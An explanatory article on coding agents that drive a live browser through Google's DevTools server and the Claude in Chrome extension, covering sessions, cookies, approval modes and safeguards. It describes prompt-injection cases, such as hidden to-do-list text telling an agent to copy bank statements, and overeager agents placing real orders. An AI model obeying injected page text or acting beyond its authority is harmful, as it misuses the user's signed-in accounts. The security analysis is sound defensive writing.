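# AI agents that write code, run it in a live browser and act on the result without human approval

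## How a model edits code, runs it in a browser and reads the result

A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading and changing a software project's files and for running commands on a computer. Several coding agents can now also operate a web browser through a browser bridge, software that carries the model's commands to a running browser and returns the results. Much of this communication relies on two standards: the Chrome DevTools Protocol, which debugging tools use to control Chrome, and the Model Context Protocol, which programs use to offer tools to a model. With a bridge, the agent can write code, run it in an open page, see what happened and change the code again, often for many rounds with no person approving each step.

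Developers usually use these agents to check that a page works without clicking through it by hand after every change. But the browser the agent controls may be the developer's own, signed in to mail, documents and company systems, and the agent's clicks and scripts work there just as they do on the page under test.

### The loop

Anthropic's *Use Claude Code with Chrome*, the manual for connecting its coding agent to a browser, gives the example of a developer who has just rewritten the code that checks input to a login form. The developer asks the agent to open the site, which runs only on the developer's own machine, submit invalid data and see whether the right error messages appear. The agent loads the page, fills in the form, submits it and reads the result. If a message is missing, the agent can look at the errors the browser has recorded, edit the source file that caused them, reload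 the page and try again. Anthropic calls this a "build-test-verify" workflow in its help pages.

The program that drives such a loop is short. The example in OpenAI's developer guide to computer use is well under a hundred lines long. It sends the task to the model, which replies with either a final answer or code to run. If the reply is code, the program runs it, sends back the output, such as text or a screenshot, and waits for the next reply. If the twentieth reply is still not a final answer, the program stops with an error. No step involves a person. Whoever builds the system has to supply the component that executes the code, and permission rules belong in that component.

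The model needs seconds, sometimes longer, to choose its next action, and the page keeps running in the meantime, so the action can hit the wrong target. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the Forbes homepage, where an advertisement loads late and covers part of the page. An agent that chose its click before the advertisement loaded can end up clicking on the advertisement. The paper defines the fault using s_c, the state of the page when the agent checked it; s_u, its state when the action lands; and Bind(a, s), the element or value that action a refers to in state s. The fault occurs when the page has changed and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u), so that the same instruction hits a different target. Browsers have no standard way for an outside program to freeze a page while the model computes, and Jiang and colleagues found the problem widespread among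 the ten open-source agents they tested.

Their remedy is to look again just before acting, which cuts the gap from seconds to about a tenth of a second. One of OpenAI's sample programs makes a smaller check of the same kind. After approving a click, it looks up the control's position again and cancels the click if the control has moved.

### What the browser holds

A web page starts as text on a server. The browser turns the text into a tree of objects in memory, one for each heading, paragraph, button or other element, and draws the page from that tree. The tree is called the Document Object Model, or DOM. Programs can read the tree and change its structure, style or content, according to *Document Object Model (DOM)* on MDN, Mozilla's reference for web developers. These programs are nearly always written in JavaScript, the language that browsers run inside pages. If a script changes a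 heading in the tree, the heading changes on the screen but not in the text on the server.

Developers inspect and change a running page through the console, a panel in the browser's debugging tools. Basques's *Console overview*, a guide to Chrome's version, lists its two main uses as viewing messages that the page's code has logged and running JavaScript. The console can run JavaScript on the page because it has full access to the page's window, the object through which scripts reach the page and its functions. Basques's *Run JavaScript in the Console* has the reader type one line that sets the text of a button. The button changes at once, and the console prints the new text underneath as the result. This cycle of reading a line, evaluating it, printing the result and waiting for the next line provides most of what a coding agent needs. The bridge lets a model enter the lines and read the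 results in place of a developer.

### Why a script in a page carries the user's identity

The protocol that carries web pages doesn't keep information between requests, so sites need a way to recognise a user who has already signed in. MDN's *Using HTTP cookies* describes the basic system. The user sends a name and password, and if they are correct, the server replies with a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser stores, containing a session ID. The browser then sends the cookie with every request to that site, and the server checks the ID and returns the user's own version of the page. During this signed-in session, the user doesn't have to send the password again, and the server treats any request with the cookie attached as the user's, whatever made the browser send it.

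The same-origin policy stops any random website from doing that and reading the user's mail. Under this policy, browsers keep pages of different origins apart. An origin is the scheme, host and port of a page's address, and all three must match exactly. *Same-Origin Policy*, a chapter of Berkeley's CS 161 computer security textbook, gives the example of two articles on wikipedia.org, which share an origin. The http and https versions of the site do not, and neither do wikipedia.org and www.wikipedia.org. According to *Same Origin Policy*, by the web standards body W3C, one origin may broadly send information to another but may not receive information from it.

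The same-origin policy gives no protection within an origin. JavaScript runs with the origin of the page that loads it, wherever the script came from. When a script makes a request to its own origin, the browser attaches the user's cookies by default, according to MDN's *Request*. If an agent runs a script in an open webmail page, the script can therefore request the inbox or send a message, and the mail server will accept the request because the session cookie contains a valid ID. The cookie does not indicate whether the request came from the user or from code a model wrote.

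Sites can mark a cookie HttpOnly, which prevents scripts from reading it. This makes it harder to steal the session and use it from another machine, but a script running in the browser can still use the session because the browser attaches the cookie to the script's requests.

The same-origin policy also does little to restrict the agent as a whole. It restricts scripts in pages, but an agent can read one tab and type into another, as a person can. One of Anthropic's suggested tasks has the agent check tomorrow's calendar, look up the company of each outside attendee and add a note. This is useful, but it moves information between origins in a way the browser does not control.

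The browser an agent uses determines which pages it can read. Claude Code shares the login state of the user's Chrome, so it can reach any site the user is signed in to. Cloudflare's *Browser agent*, a kit for building agents on the company's servers, by default opens a fresh browser for every run, without cookies or a login. A script that can read the user's mailbox through Claude Code would therefore see only publicly visible pages in Browser agent's default setup.

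### Ways of seeing and ways of acting

The model receives a description of the page, and the type of description affects what it can miss. A screenshot shows roughly what a person would see, but only as pixels, so the model has to work out where the buttons are. It also has to scroll to find anything lower down. A text version of the DOM gives the model names, attributes and structure. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) points out that this text can include material that is off-screen or hidden from human readers. The accessibility tree is a more compact description, of the kind that screen readers for blind users rely on. It lists elements by role and label, such as a button labelled "Sign in", and leaves out much of the layout and styling. Many agents combine a screenshot with one of the text forms.

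According to *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026), text descriptions are cheaper and more reliable for filling in forms. But the labels in them come from the page's author or anyone who can post on the page, and some never show on the screen. An attacker can therefore change what an agent takes a button to be without changing anything a person would see.

An agent can control the browser by moving the mouse and pressing keys, using coordinates to specify a point on the screen. It can also give element commands, such as "click element 7", and the software finds the element. Or it can write a script.

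OpenAI recommends that GPT-6 Astra, one of its strongest models, operate the browser by writing code, with separate mouse and keyboard commands as an alternative. It explains that one call can combine several actions with loops and conditions. An agent could in principle press "Send reminder" on each of two hundred overdue invoices, looking at the page only once before and once after. Even a few actions per turn make a difference to what an agent gets done. *ComponentBench* (2026), a test of how agents handle the parts of a web page, runs the same tasks in four set-ups. Three allow one action per step. The fourth has a richer tool set and allows up to four, so an agent can take up to eighty actions in twenty steps instead of twenty. *ComponentBench* therefore does not treat that set-up as a like-for-like comparison.

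Scripts can also do things that the on-screen controls don't allow. The code in OpenAI's examples runs outside the page, through a library that operates the browser or the desktop, and much of what it produces is ordinary clicks and keystrokes. JavaScript evaluated inside the page can also call the page's own functions, read data the page has loaded but not displayed, and send requests that no button sends. Cloudflare's kit goes further, letting the model write code that uses any command in the Chrome DevTools Protocol. *Back to Basics* (2026), a study of general web agents, removed JavaScript evaluation from the agents it tested, listing it among the actions that "bypass the page or need the open web". The study also barred the scripts that carry out its own tasks from calling JavaScript directly, so that every recorded step acts on something visible in the screenshot.

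This freedom makes the agent's actions harder to check. In one OpenAI sample, the agent makes a visitor's badge, and a few lines of code restrict it to typing the name "Mira" into one field and clicking one button. Such a rule is easy to write for clicks and typing. Checking an arbitrary script means working out what it will do before it runs, which is much harder for a person glancing at a prompt and isn't easy for software either.

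### Three kinds of change

Edits to source files are the easiest to undo. Most software projects use version control, which lets a developer restore any saved version of a file. Claude Code also keeps its own checkpoints, but Anthropic warns that rewinding to one undoes the agent's direct edits and not changes that shell commands made to files.

A change to the live page is even easier to lose. If an agent rewrites a heading in the DOM, or a developer does it by hand in Chrome's debugging tools, the change exists only in that browser's memory. Emelianova notes in *Changes*, a guide to the panel that tracks such edits, that they disappear on reload. Chrome can save some edits to a local folder and serve them again after a reload, but not edits made directly in the DOM tree, according to Chrome for Developers' *Override web content and HTTP response headers locally*.

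Requests to a server carry the most risk. If the agent has sent an email, paid a bill or deleted a customer record, neither reloading the page nor using version control on the developer's machine will undo it. Whether anyone can reverse the change depends on the server and the people who run it. The change may not matter on a test copy with invented data, but on a live system with real users and accounts it may be permanent.

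A single line of script can belong to either of the last two kinds, depending on how the page works. Setting the text of a label affects only the browser, but setting the text of a field may also send data to the server if the page saves its fields automatically. Under OpenAI's cautious advice on confirmations, typing sensitive information into a form already counts as transmitting it.

### Where a person can step in

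Prompt injection is text in a page, file or message that an agent wrongly obeys as an instruction. Whoever wrote the text can then use the authority that the user gave the agent.

An overeager action is a step an agent takes to help with its task but which goes beyond what the user authorised. This can happen without an attacker, as when an agent told to test a checkout page places a real order on a saved card.

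The first chance to prevent either is when the agent connects to the browser. Claude Code gets no browser tools until the user turns them on. A setting in a project's files cannot turn them on, because if it could, a repository downloaded from a stranger could connect the agent to the user's browser. The user can then limit which sites the agent may use. Allowing only the test site rules out most of the harm described above, but it also keeps the agent from using the calendar and the mailbox.

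Users can also approve single actions. Irshad and colleagues describe a range from no confirmation at all to the user doing everything by hand. They place most products in between, pausing before certain sensitive operations or handing control back to the user for a step. Claude Code, for instance, stops at login pages and CAPTCHAs and asks the user to deal with them. Its approval prompt also lets the user allow every action on a site for the rest of the session, which amounts to approving the site instead of each action.

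A user's approval is a useful safeguard only to the extent that the prompt describes the action accurately. Irshad and colleagues argue that current prompts often take their wording from the model or from labels on the page, both of which an attacker can influence, so the user can approve one action while the browser carries out another. They propose taking the recipient, amount and destination from the form that the browser is about to submit, and displaying them in a part of the browser window that the page can't alter.

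The last step is to read the result. OpenAI tells developers to check the actual outcome rather than rely on the model's final answer. Its badge program does this by reading the finished page and raising an error if the badge is missing. A developer can discard a bad source edit found in this kind of review, but can only write to the recipient if the agent has already sent an unwanted email.

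## Chrome DevTools for agents: Google's link between coding agents and Chrome

Chrome DevTools for agents is an open-source program from Google that connects coding agents to Chrome. It runs on the developer's own computer and gives an agent much of what a person gets from Chrome's debugging tools, including the console, the list of network requests and the ability to run JavaScript in a page. It works with any agent that supports the Model Context Protocol (MCP), including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Copilot and Google's own agents.

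### From preview to version 1.7

Google released Chrome DevTools for agents as a public preview on 23 September 2025, under the name Chrome DevTools MCP. Google's announcement, *Chrome DevTools (MCP) for your AI agent* (Chrome for Developers, 2025), described coding agents as "effectively programming with a blindfold on". Unless an agent had another way to use a browser, it could rewrite a form, but a person had to open the page, try the form and describe what went wrong.

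The preview normally opened a separate Chrome with its own profile, the folder where a browser keeps cookies, history and settings. A fresh profile has no logins, which is safe but inconvenient because many bugs appear only after a user signs in. On 11 December 2025 Google announced that an agent could instead connect to the Chrome the developer was already using. Chrome for Developers' *Let your Coding Agent debug your browser session with Chrome DevTools MCP* (2025) describes how a developer who notices a failing request in the network panel can select it and have the agent investigate. The feature needed Chrome 144, then in beta.

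Version 1.0 came out on 19 May 2026 under the current name. It includes a command-line interface, which lets an agent combine several browser actions in one script, and written instructions for agents on using the tools for particular jobs. According to Chrome for Developers' *Streamline your AI coding workflow with Chrome DevTools for agents 1.0* (2026), agents can also run Google's automated audits of page quality, test browser extensions and look for memory leaks.

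Google has since released new versions every few weeks. The program had reached version 1.7.0 by 25 August 2026, according to Chrome for Developers' *What's new in DevTools (Chrome 152)* (2026). In September, Google added a setting that lets an agent inspect pages without running any JavaScript in them.

### The layers between the agent and Chrome

A command from the model passes through several pieces of software before it takes effect in the browser. Osmani (2025), writing from inside the Google team that built the tool, describes them in *Give your AI eyes*.

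The agent starts Google's program, an MCP server, as a separate process on the same machine. The server gives the agent a list of tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary English and a definition of the inputs it accepts. The agent sends this list to the model along with the user's request. To use a tool, the model writes the tool's name and inputs. The agent passes this call to the server and returns the server's reply to the model as text or an image. Because MCP fixes the format of these messages, Google could write the tools once for every agent that supports the standard.

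The server carries out the calls using Puppeteer, a library that developers have long used to control Chrome from their own programs, mostly for testing. Puppeteer handles details that a simple script would often get wrong, such as waiting for a page to finish loading.

Puppeteer in turn sends commands through the Chrome DevTools Protocol (CDP), which OpenAI's Codex also uses. Each command names an area of the browser and an operation. For example, `Page.navigate` opens an address and `Runtime.evaluate` runs JavaScript. Chrome carries out the command and returns the result. It also sends messages without waiting for a command, such as when a page logs an error or a network request finishes. The server keeps these messages so that the model can retrieve them later. A single click by the model may take several CDP commands, because the software has to find the element, scroll to it, move the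 mouse there and press the button.

Google's server, unlike Cloudflare's kit, limits the model to a list of tools. But one of those tools runs any JavaScript the model writes, so the list restricts the agent less than it might appear to.

### The main tools

Google's *Chrome DevTools for agents*, the manual that comes with the program, lists 45 tools for version 1.1.1, some of which a developer has to turn on first. Many do what a person could do with a mouse and keyboard, such as click, drag, fill in a form, upload a file, or open and close tabs. Others simulate a slow network or record how long a page takes to load.

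The agent usually reads a page with `take_snapshot`, which returns a text outline based on the accessibility tree, with an identifier for each element. To press a button, the agent passes the button's identifier to `click`. When the layout matters, it can capture an image of the page with `take_screenshot`.

`list_console_messages` returns what the page has logged, and `get_console_message` gives the details of one message. These can include a stack trace, the chain of function calls that led to the message. Websites often ship their JavaScript in a compressed, hard-to-read form, so the server translates the trace back to lines in the developer's original files, where the agent can make its edits. Since early 2026 the agent has also been able to read messages from before the latest page load, according to Chrome for Developers' *What's new in DevTools (Chrome 145)*. This helps when a form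 fails and then sends the user to a new page.

With `list_network_requests` and `get_network_request`, an agent can inspect traffic between the page and its servers. It can see that an image returned a "not found" error, or that pressing a button sent no request. Requests also carry session cookies in their headers. Google offers a setting that removes some sensitive headers before the agent sees them, but it is off by default. Debugging tools can read cookies even if they are marked HttpOnly.

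The most flexible tool is `evaluate_script`. The model writes a JavaScript function, and the server runs it in the selected page. The model can also pass elements from the snapshot to the function by their identifiers. The tool returns the function's result as JSON, a text format for data. JSON can hold numbers, text and lists but not page elements, so a function that looks up a heading has to return the heading's text.

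Glama, a directory of MCP servers, has a copy of the tool's source code, including the description that the model reads. One sample function in that description returns the page's title and another sends a network request, so requests from inside the page are an intended use of the tool. On a signed-in site, those requests can carry the user's cookies. The code also labels the tool as one that may change things. An agent program can use that label when deciding whether to ask the user first, but the label is the same whether a function reads a title or deletes an account.

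For simple jobs, Google offers a "slim" mode with only three tools, which open pages, take screenshots and run scripts. An agent can still do most things in this mode, because a script can read text, fill in fields and press buttons.

### An invented example: a basket with no total

Suppose that a shop's basket page, running on the developer's own machine with test data, lists two items at 1,299.00 and 20.50. The total reads "NaN", short for "not a number", which is what JavaScript produces when it fails to turn text into a number. The developer asks the agent to find the cause and fix it. The agent might proceed like this:

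1. It calls `navigate_page` with the address of the basket. No browser is open yet, so the server starts Chrome first.

2. It calls `take_snapshot` and finds the two prices and the faulty total in the outline.

3. It calls `list_console_messages` and finds one warning, "Basket total is not a number". A call to `get_console_message` traces the warning to line 14 of a file named `basket.js`.

4. That line converts each price from text to a number, so the agent calls `evaluate_script` to try the conversion on the page's own prices:

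```
() => [...document.querySelectorAll(".price")]
  .map(el => [el.textContent, String(Number(el.textContent))])
```

The function returns each price as text, followed by the result of the conversion: `[["1,299.00","NaN"],["20.50","20.5"]]`. The comma makes the first conversion fail, and adding 20.5 to NaN gives NaN.

5. It edits `basket.js` so that the code removes commas before converting, changing `Number(text)` to `Number(text.replaceAll(",", ""))`. It does this with its own file tools, without the MCP server.

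6. It calls `navigate_page` again to reload the page.

7. It calls `evaluate_script` to read the new total as a number, and gets back `1319.5`.

The console helped only because the shop's programmers had written a warning. JavaScript doesn't treat NaN as an error, so the console would otherwise have been empty, and the agent would have had to work from the snapshot and the code.

The fourth step uses `String` because JSON cannot represent NaN. Without it, the failed conversion would have come back as `null`, and the agent could have concluded that the price was missing from the page.

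The last check is also weaker than it looks. The sum is right, but a screenshot would show that a customer now sees 1319.5 where the shop presumably wants 1,319.50. Running the code also tests only the cases the agent tries, and here it tried one. A German version of the shop would have a worse problem, because people there write the two prices as 1.299,00 and 20,50. Removing the commas leaves 1.29900, which JavaScript reads as a little under 1.30, and 2050. The page would then show a plausible but far too high total of about 2,051, with no NaN and no warning.

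### Whether the tools improve agents' fixes

In its 2025 announcement, Google claimed that browser access makes agents more accurate at finding and fixing problems, but gave no figures. The figures it has published since come from customers.

The most detailed accounts are in Chrome for Developers' *How Policybazaar cut auditing overhead by 92% and accelerated screen delivery*, from November 2026. Engineers at Policybazaar, a large Indian insurance platform, used to check the speed and layout of its roughly 30 landing pages by hand. The company reports that agents cut this manual work by 92%. Pensionbazaar, a retirement-planning service from the same group, says that building and testing a new page now takes a few hours instead of about four days, and that people report over 90% fewer interface bugs in its new screens.

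Both companies introduced the browser tools together with Modern Web Guidance, Google's collection of instructions on current web techniques, so the figures don't isolate the gain from letting the agent see the page. People who spend less time checking pages by hand may also report fewer bugs, which weakens the bug count as evidence. Chrome for Developers' *Chrome DevTools for agents*, the product's overview page, adds that one customer automatically diagnoses and fixes 90% of recurring faults in which a page's content jumps about as it loads. This customer also used both products, and the overview doesn't explain how the figure was calculated.

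Google has published no comparison of the same agent fixing the same bugs with and without the browser tools. Reading the error message very likely helps with a bug like the one in the basket, but how much is unknown.

### Four ways to connect

The tools are much the same whichever browser the server connects to, but the developer's choice of browser largely determines what the agent can reach with them.

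| Connection | Which Chrome | What the agent can reach | Who else can get in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated profile (the default) | A new one, with a profile of its own | Pages it opens, plus logins left over from earlier runs | Other copies of the server, which share the profile |
| Temporary profile | A new one, whose profile disappears when it closes | Pages and logins from this run only | No other copy of the server shares the profile |
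| Debugging port | One that the developer starts with a port open | Everything in that Chrome, which can't use the everyday profile | Any program on the computer |
| Running browser | The one the developer already uses | All open windows, cookies and stored data of one profile | Programs whose connection the user allows |

By default, the server gives the agent a dedicated profile, separate from the developer's everyday browser, but doesn't clear it between runs. If a developer signs in to a customer database there on Monday, an agent working on an unrelated project on Friday may find the session still open. The temporary profile avoids this but requires a new login every time.

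Both browsers run on the developer's machine, so even an agent using an empty browser profile can open any page on the company's internal network that doesn't require a password.

The debugging port is for agents that run in a sandbox, a closed-off environment from which they can't start Chrome. The developer starts Chrome with a port open through which other software can send it commands. Google warns that any application on the machine can then connect and control the browser, and tells developers not to visit sensitive sites while the port is open. To limit the damage, Chrome does not open the port on the user's normal profile. This protects the user's existing logins, but not any new ones made in the browser that has the port open.

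Joining the running browser exposes far more data than the other connections do. The agent gets access to "all data in your browser profile", including open tabs and cookies, according to Chrome for Developers' *Connect your AI agent to your personal browser with auto-connect*. Google recommends it where the other connections work poorly, such as for company dashboards behind a complicated login or a bug that took a person twenty clicks to reproduce. In one of Google's examples, the submit button on the current page overlaps the footer. The agent adds a style rule to the open tab, and the source code changes only after the developer sees the button move.

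### What the user approves

Remote debugging is off in Chrome by default, so a developer who wants an agent to use a running browser must first turn it on in one of Chrome's internal settings pages. The developer must also configure the server to connect to a running browser. Each time the server requests a debugging session, Chrome shows a dialog where the user can allow or refuse it. During the session, a banner across the top of the window reads "Chrome is being controlled by automated test software".

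Google's guides mention no further prompt from Chrome after the user clicks Allow, even for moving to another tab, running a script or submitting a form. In Google's suggested test, the developer asks the agent to check a website's speed and allows the connection, and the server then opens the site and starts recording. Any approval of individual actions has to come from the program that runs the agent, and programs differ in how they handle this.

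Google says the dialog is meant to guard against malware that tries to attach to the browser unnoticed, and it is useful for that. It is less useful for supervising an agent the user has chosen to connect, because the user decides before the agent has opened a page, and the decision covers every window of the profile, including a mailbox unrelated to the bug. The banner shows that something is controlling Chrome, but not what it is doing. If a user has separate work and private profiles active, the server connects to whichever one Chrome treats as the default.

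The debugging port has no such dialog in Google's instructions. It exposes a less valuable browser, but to any program that finds the port.

### Settings that narrow the agent's reach

Developers can set tighter limits in the server's configuration by listing blocked addresses and, from Chrome 149, allowed ones, according to the settings reference on Chrome for Developers. Allowing only the test site would keep an agent in the running browser from loading the user's mail or bank, and is probably the setting that improves safety most. Both lists are empty by default. An agent that may edit any file on the machine could also edit the configuration, unless the program running the agent prevents this.

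Another setting turns off JavaScript execution. It removes `evaluate_script` and blocks less obvious routes, such as URLs that contain code. According to Chrome for Developers' *New in DevTools* (2026), the setting is meant to let agents inspect pages without evaluating scripts. The agent can still click and type, which is enough to send an email from an open mailbox.

Tools that read or write files can use only the folders that the agent program or the developer has named, or a temporary folder if they have named none. This restriction matters because the agent can upload files to websites. The command-line version, however, has allowed any path by default since September.

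Google has also built limits on which sites an agent may reach into Chrome for its own Gemini agent, a separate product.

### Google's warnings

Google warns in the manual that the server lets agents "inspect, debug, and modify any data in the browser", and advises users not to expose sensitive or personal information that they don't want to share with agents. Chrome for Developers' *Get started with Chrome DevTools for agents* adds that an agent connected to a signed-in browser "can effectively act on your behalf". Osmani had suggested in 2025 keeping the agent away from sensitive sites where the user is signed in.

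This advice is hard to reconcile with the running-browser feature, which is useful mainly because the user is already signed in. Google tells users of that feature to connect only agents they trust and to be careful about what they put in prompts. Neither precaution protects against prompt injection, because a trustworthy agent with a carefully worded task still reads whatever the open pages contain. A support dashboard, for example, is full of text from strangers. Google does turn off by default two features that would give pages more influence by letting a website supply its own tools for the agent to call.

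The server also passes page content from the browser to the agent. If the agent's model runs in a data centre, as most do, the content goes to the company that operates the model.

Google's documentation is inconsistent about what data Google receives. The guide to the running-browser feature says that the server sends no browser data, session tokens or telemetry to Google. According to the manual and the settings reference, the server collects usage statistics by default, including how often tool calls succeed and details of the user's set-up. The performance tools may also send the addresses of the pages they measure to a Google service, to look up how fast those pages load for real visitors. The address of an internal page can be confidential, since it may contain a customer's name or the title of an unannounced product. Developers can turn off the statistics and the address look-up with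 separate settings.

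## Claude Code and the Claude in Chrome extension: work in a signed-in browser

Google's server opens a separate browser profile unless the developer specifies otherwise. Claude Code instead controls the browser through Claude in Chrome, an extension the user installs in an existing browser, and shares that browser's logins from the start.

Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* (2025) announced the link between Claude Code and the extension on 18 December, along with the extension's release to all paid plans. Anthropic described the link as its most requested feature.

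### From the terminal to the page

Claude Code usually runs in a terminal, a window for typed commands, while the extension runs inside the browser. Browsers keep extensions apart from other programs on the computer, so the two connect through Chrome's native messaging, which lets an extension exchange messages with a helper program called the native messaging host. Chrome finds the helper through a configuration file that Claude Code installs the first time the user turns on the browser connection. Chrome reads this file only at start-up, so Anthropic tells users to restart Chrome if Claude Code can't detect the extension.

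A command from the model then travels like this:

1. The model chooses a browser tool, such as one that opens a page. Claude Code presents these tools to the model as an MCP server named `claude-in-chrome`.
2. Claude Code passes the command to the native messaging host. On a Mac it does so through a socket, a channel between programs on the same machine, according to Trail of Bits' *Claude in Chrome MCP Troubleshooting*, a repair guide from a security firm.
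3. The host hands the command to the extension's service worker, a script that the browser runs in the background.
4. The service worker carries out the command in the page, and the result returns by the same route.

The extension needs broad permissions for the last step. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* lists fifteen that the user grants at installation. The most powerful is `debugger`, which the extension uses to click, type and take screenshots. It gives the extension access to the Chrome DevTools Protocol, so the extension sends the page commands similar to those from Google's server, but from inside the browser.

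The connection between Claude Code and the browser breaks fairly easily. During a long session the extension's service worker can go idle, and the user has to reconnect it. A pop-up dialog on the page also blocks all commands until the user dismisses it. The extension and Claude Code must be signed in to the same Anthropic account and organisation. Anthropic lists a company network that rejects traffic to an Anthropic server as one cause of a failed connection, which suggests that some sessions also depend on a connection over the internet.

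### What the extension can do

Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome*, a threat analysis by the research group of an AI security company, describes the tools in the extension's system prompt (the model's standing instructions). Three of the tools let Claude see a page. `read_page` returns an outline with an identifier for each control, `get_page_text` extracts the text of an article or similar page, and `computer` takes screenshots. Claude can also click, type, fill in forms, switch tabs, upload files and record its actions as an animated image.

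Other tools serve the same purpose as Chrome's debugging panels. Claude can read console messages, and Anthropic advises users to say which errors they are looking for because the full log can be very long. Claude can also list a tab's network requests. The list leaves out headers and message bodies, so it reveals less than Google's equivalent does by default. Zenity Labs warns that it can still expose session identifiers, private IDs and OAuth tokens, which let one service act in a user's account at another. Without headers and bodies, these secrets would appear only if a site put them in the request addresses, as some sites do.

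Claude can also run any JavaScript it writes in the open page, and such scripts can use the user's session.

Browser actions run in a visible window, so a user watching can see a wrong click as it happens. Watching is much less useful with scripts, because a script can fetch a hundred messages from a mail server without changing anything on the screen.

### What the shared login makes possible

For a developer, the main benefit is testing pages behind a sign-in. The agent can run its usual loop on a company's administration panel as the developer sees it, without a test account or a login script.

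Anthropic suggests uses well beyond testing. In one, Claude reads a file of customer contacts and enters each name, email address and phone number in the company's customer database. In another, it drafts a project update from recent code changes and types it into a Google Doc. Claude can work the same way in Gmail, Notion or any other web application the user is signed in to, without an API connector (a purpose-built link between the model and one service). A connector usually has its own limited permissions, whereas in the browser the agent has the same rights on a site as the user.

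Claude opens its own tabs and keeps them in a group, which makes them easy to tell from the user's. These tabs still use the user's signed-in accounts, so if Claude opens Gmail in a new tab, it gets the user's mailbox.

At a login page, Claude normally hands over to the user. A beta feature on Macs lets users of the password manager 1Password approve the login with a fingerprint or similar check, and 1Password then fills in the password without showing it to Claude. After the login, though, Claude can use the account like any other signed-in account.

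### Zenity's warnings and Anthropic's advice

Zenity Labs objects most to the extension being signed in to every site where the user is signed in, with no setting to change this. It considers prompt injection the main threat. With the right access, a hijacked agent could empty an inbox, shut down a company's cloud servers or send internal files to an outsider. The possible damage depends on whose browser it is, since an agent can do more damage with a finance director's sessions than with a trainee's.

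Zenity Labs describes the JavaScript tool as "XSS as-a-service". XSS, or cross-site scripting, is an attack that runs an outsider's script in a website's pages, where it can use the visitor's session. The consequences are comparable, but ordinary cross-site scripting needs a flaw in the website, which the site's owner can repair. To exploit the JavaScript tool, an attacker has to manipulate the model and get past Anthropic's checks, and the website's owner can do little about either. Zenity Labs did not demonstrate such an attack in this analysis, but its parent company later reported account takeovers through the extension, according to SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking*.

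Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* names prompt injection as the biggest risk and gives the example of a to-do list with invisible text that tells Claude to copy the user's bank statements into a shared document. Anthropic trains the model to refuse such instructions and uses separate models, called classifiers, to screen incoming content and proposed actions. It says the remaining risk "is not zero".

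Anthropic also advises users to start with simple tasks on trusted sites, avoid pages where strangers can post, and stop the agent if it opens unexpected sites or asks for sensitive information. It recommends using a separate browser profile without access to banking, health or government accounts. This is probably the best of the suggestions, because it works even if the user doesn't notice anything wrong.

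Anthropic also "strongly" advises against using the extension for work accounts with sensitive company data, or on sites that contain other people's personal information. A customer database almost certainly falls under both warnings, yet Anthropic lists filling one in as an example use. Gmail also contains other people's personal information. A developer who followed the safety advice strictly would have to give up many of the tasks that make the shared login useful. Anthropic leaves that choice to the user, who remains responsible for everything Claude does in the browser, including messages it sends and purchases it makes.

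### Who approves an action

Users can set the level of approval in the extension's side panel or in Claude Code, depending on where they start the task. The settings have different names but correspond roughly:

| Side panel | Claude Code | Who reviews the agent's actions |
|---|---|---|
| Manually approve (formerly "Ask before acting") | Manual mode | The user |
| Automatically approve | Auto mode | An action classifier, which allows or blocks each action it reviews |
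| Skip all approvals (formerly "Act without asking") | Bypass permissions | Nobody, for most actions |

The automatic settings in Claude Code and the Chrome extension use the same mechanism, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*. The extension's current side panel opens in its automatic setting, and Anthropic has made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor. In both products, the approval prompts return if the classifier repeatedly blocks actions.

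Claude Code inherits a separate layer of site permissions from the extension. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes a prompt that lets the user allow the action, always allow actions on that site, or decline. Even on a site the user always allows, Claude is supposed to ask again before it downloads a file, enters potentially sensitive information or grants an authorisation. Companies can add their own lists of allowed and blocked sites.

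Auto mode bypasses much of this layer. When the classifier itself approves a browser call to a site, the extension skips its own check of that site for that call, presumably to avoid asking a person about something the classifier has just approved. But a developer who has allowed only the test site may not get the prompt they expect before the agent opens another site. By default, the classifier allows navigation to pages on the developer's own machine, to trusted internal domains and to addresses that the user has named. It blocks browser actions that could send page content, cookies or credentials to another origin.

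The exemption does not apply if the user's permission rules deny Claude in Chrome access to even one site. The extension then goes back to checking every site itself. The exemption also seems not to cover a call that one of the user's own rules has already allowed, since the classifier never reviews that call. According to Anthropic, Claude Code enforces deny rules whatever the model does, so they are firmer than instructions in a prompt.

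In VS Code, if a session connected to the browser automatically at start-up, Claude Code asks before acting on a site the user hasn't allowed, even in auto mode or with permissions bypassed. According to the manual, typing `@browser` stops these prompts in those two modes. But in its changelog for 9 October 2026, Anthropic says that VS Code now asks in every session, including those connected with `@browser`, so it isn't clear how much typing `@browser` still changes.

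Some limits are meant to apply in every mode. Claude must get explicit permission before permanently deleting anything, and may not make purchases, create accounts or trade shares. An earlier copy of Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* banned permanent deletions outright. The extension's store listing, Chrome Web Store's *Claude*, says Claude asks before making a purchase, which the guide forbids.

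Anthropic says that nothing automatically checks Claude's actions when the user skips all approvals, so it is also unclear what enforces the limits. The limits presumably depend on the model's training and instructions. Zenity Labs calls limits of this kind "soft boundaries", which a skilled attacker can get around.

### Untrusted projects and files with secrets

Until October 2026, the settings in a repository could turn on the browser connection, which a project's files can no longer do. A developer who downloaded a stranger's code just to look at it could have ended up with an agent that was connected to the browser while reading files the stranger had written.

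Since 5 October, Claude Code has ignored any setting in a project's files that turns on the browser, and it shows a warning. Project files also can't start a session in auto mode or with permissions bypassed. Users can turn on the browser with a startup option, the `/chrome` command or their personal settings.

This protection doesn't help a developer who has already chosen to connect the browser by default, because that personal setting applies in every project, including the stranger's. Turning the browser on for one session at a time is safer, and Anthropic recommends it to anyone who finds that the browser tools take up too much of the model's context window.

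Uploads carry a different risk, because they move files from the developer's computer to a website. Claude Code refuses to upload files whose names or folders are normally used for credentials. These include `.env` files (which often hold passwords for a project's services), files ending in `.pem` or `.key`, and anything in the `.ssh` folder, where developers keep the keys to their servers. An agent asked to attach a log to a bug report doesn't need these files, but a malicious page might contain a request to upload them.

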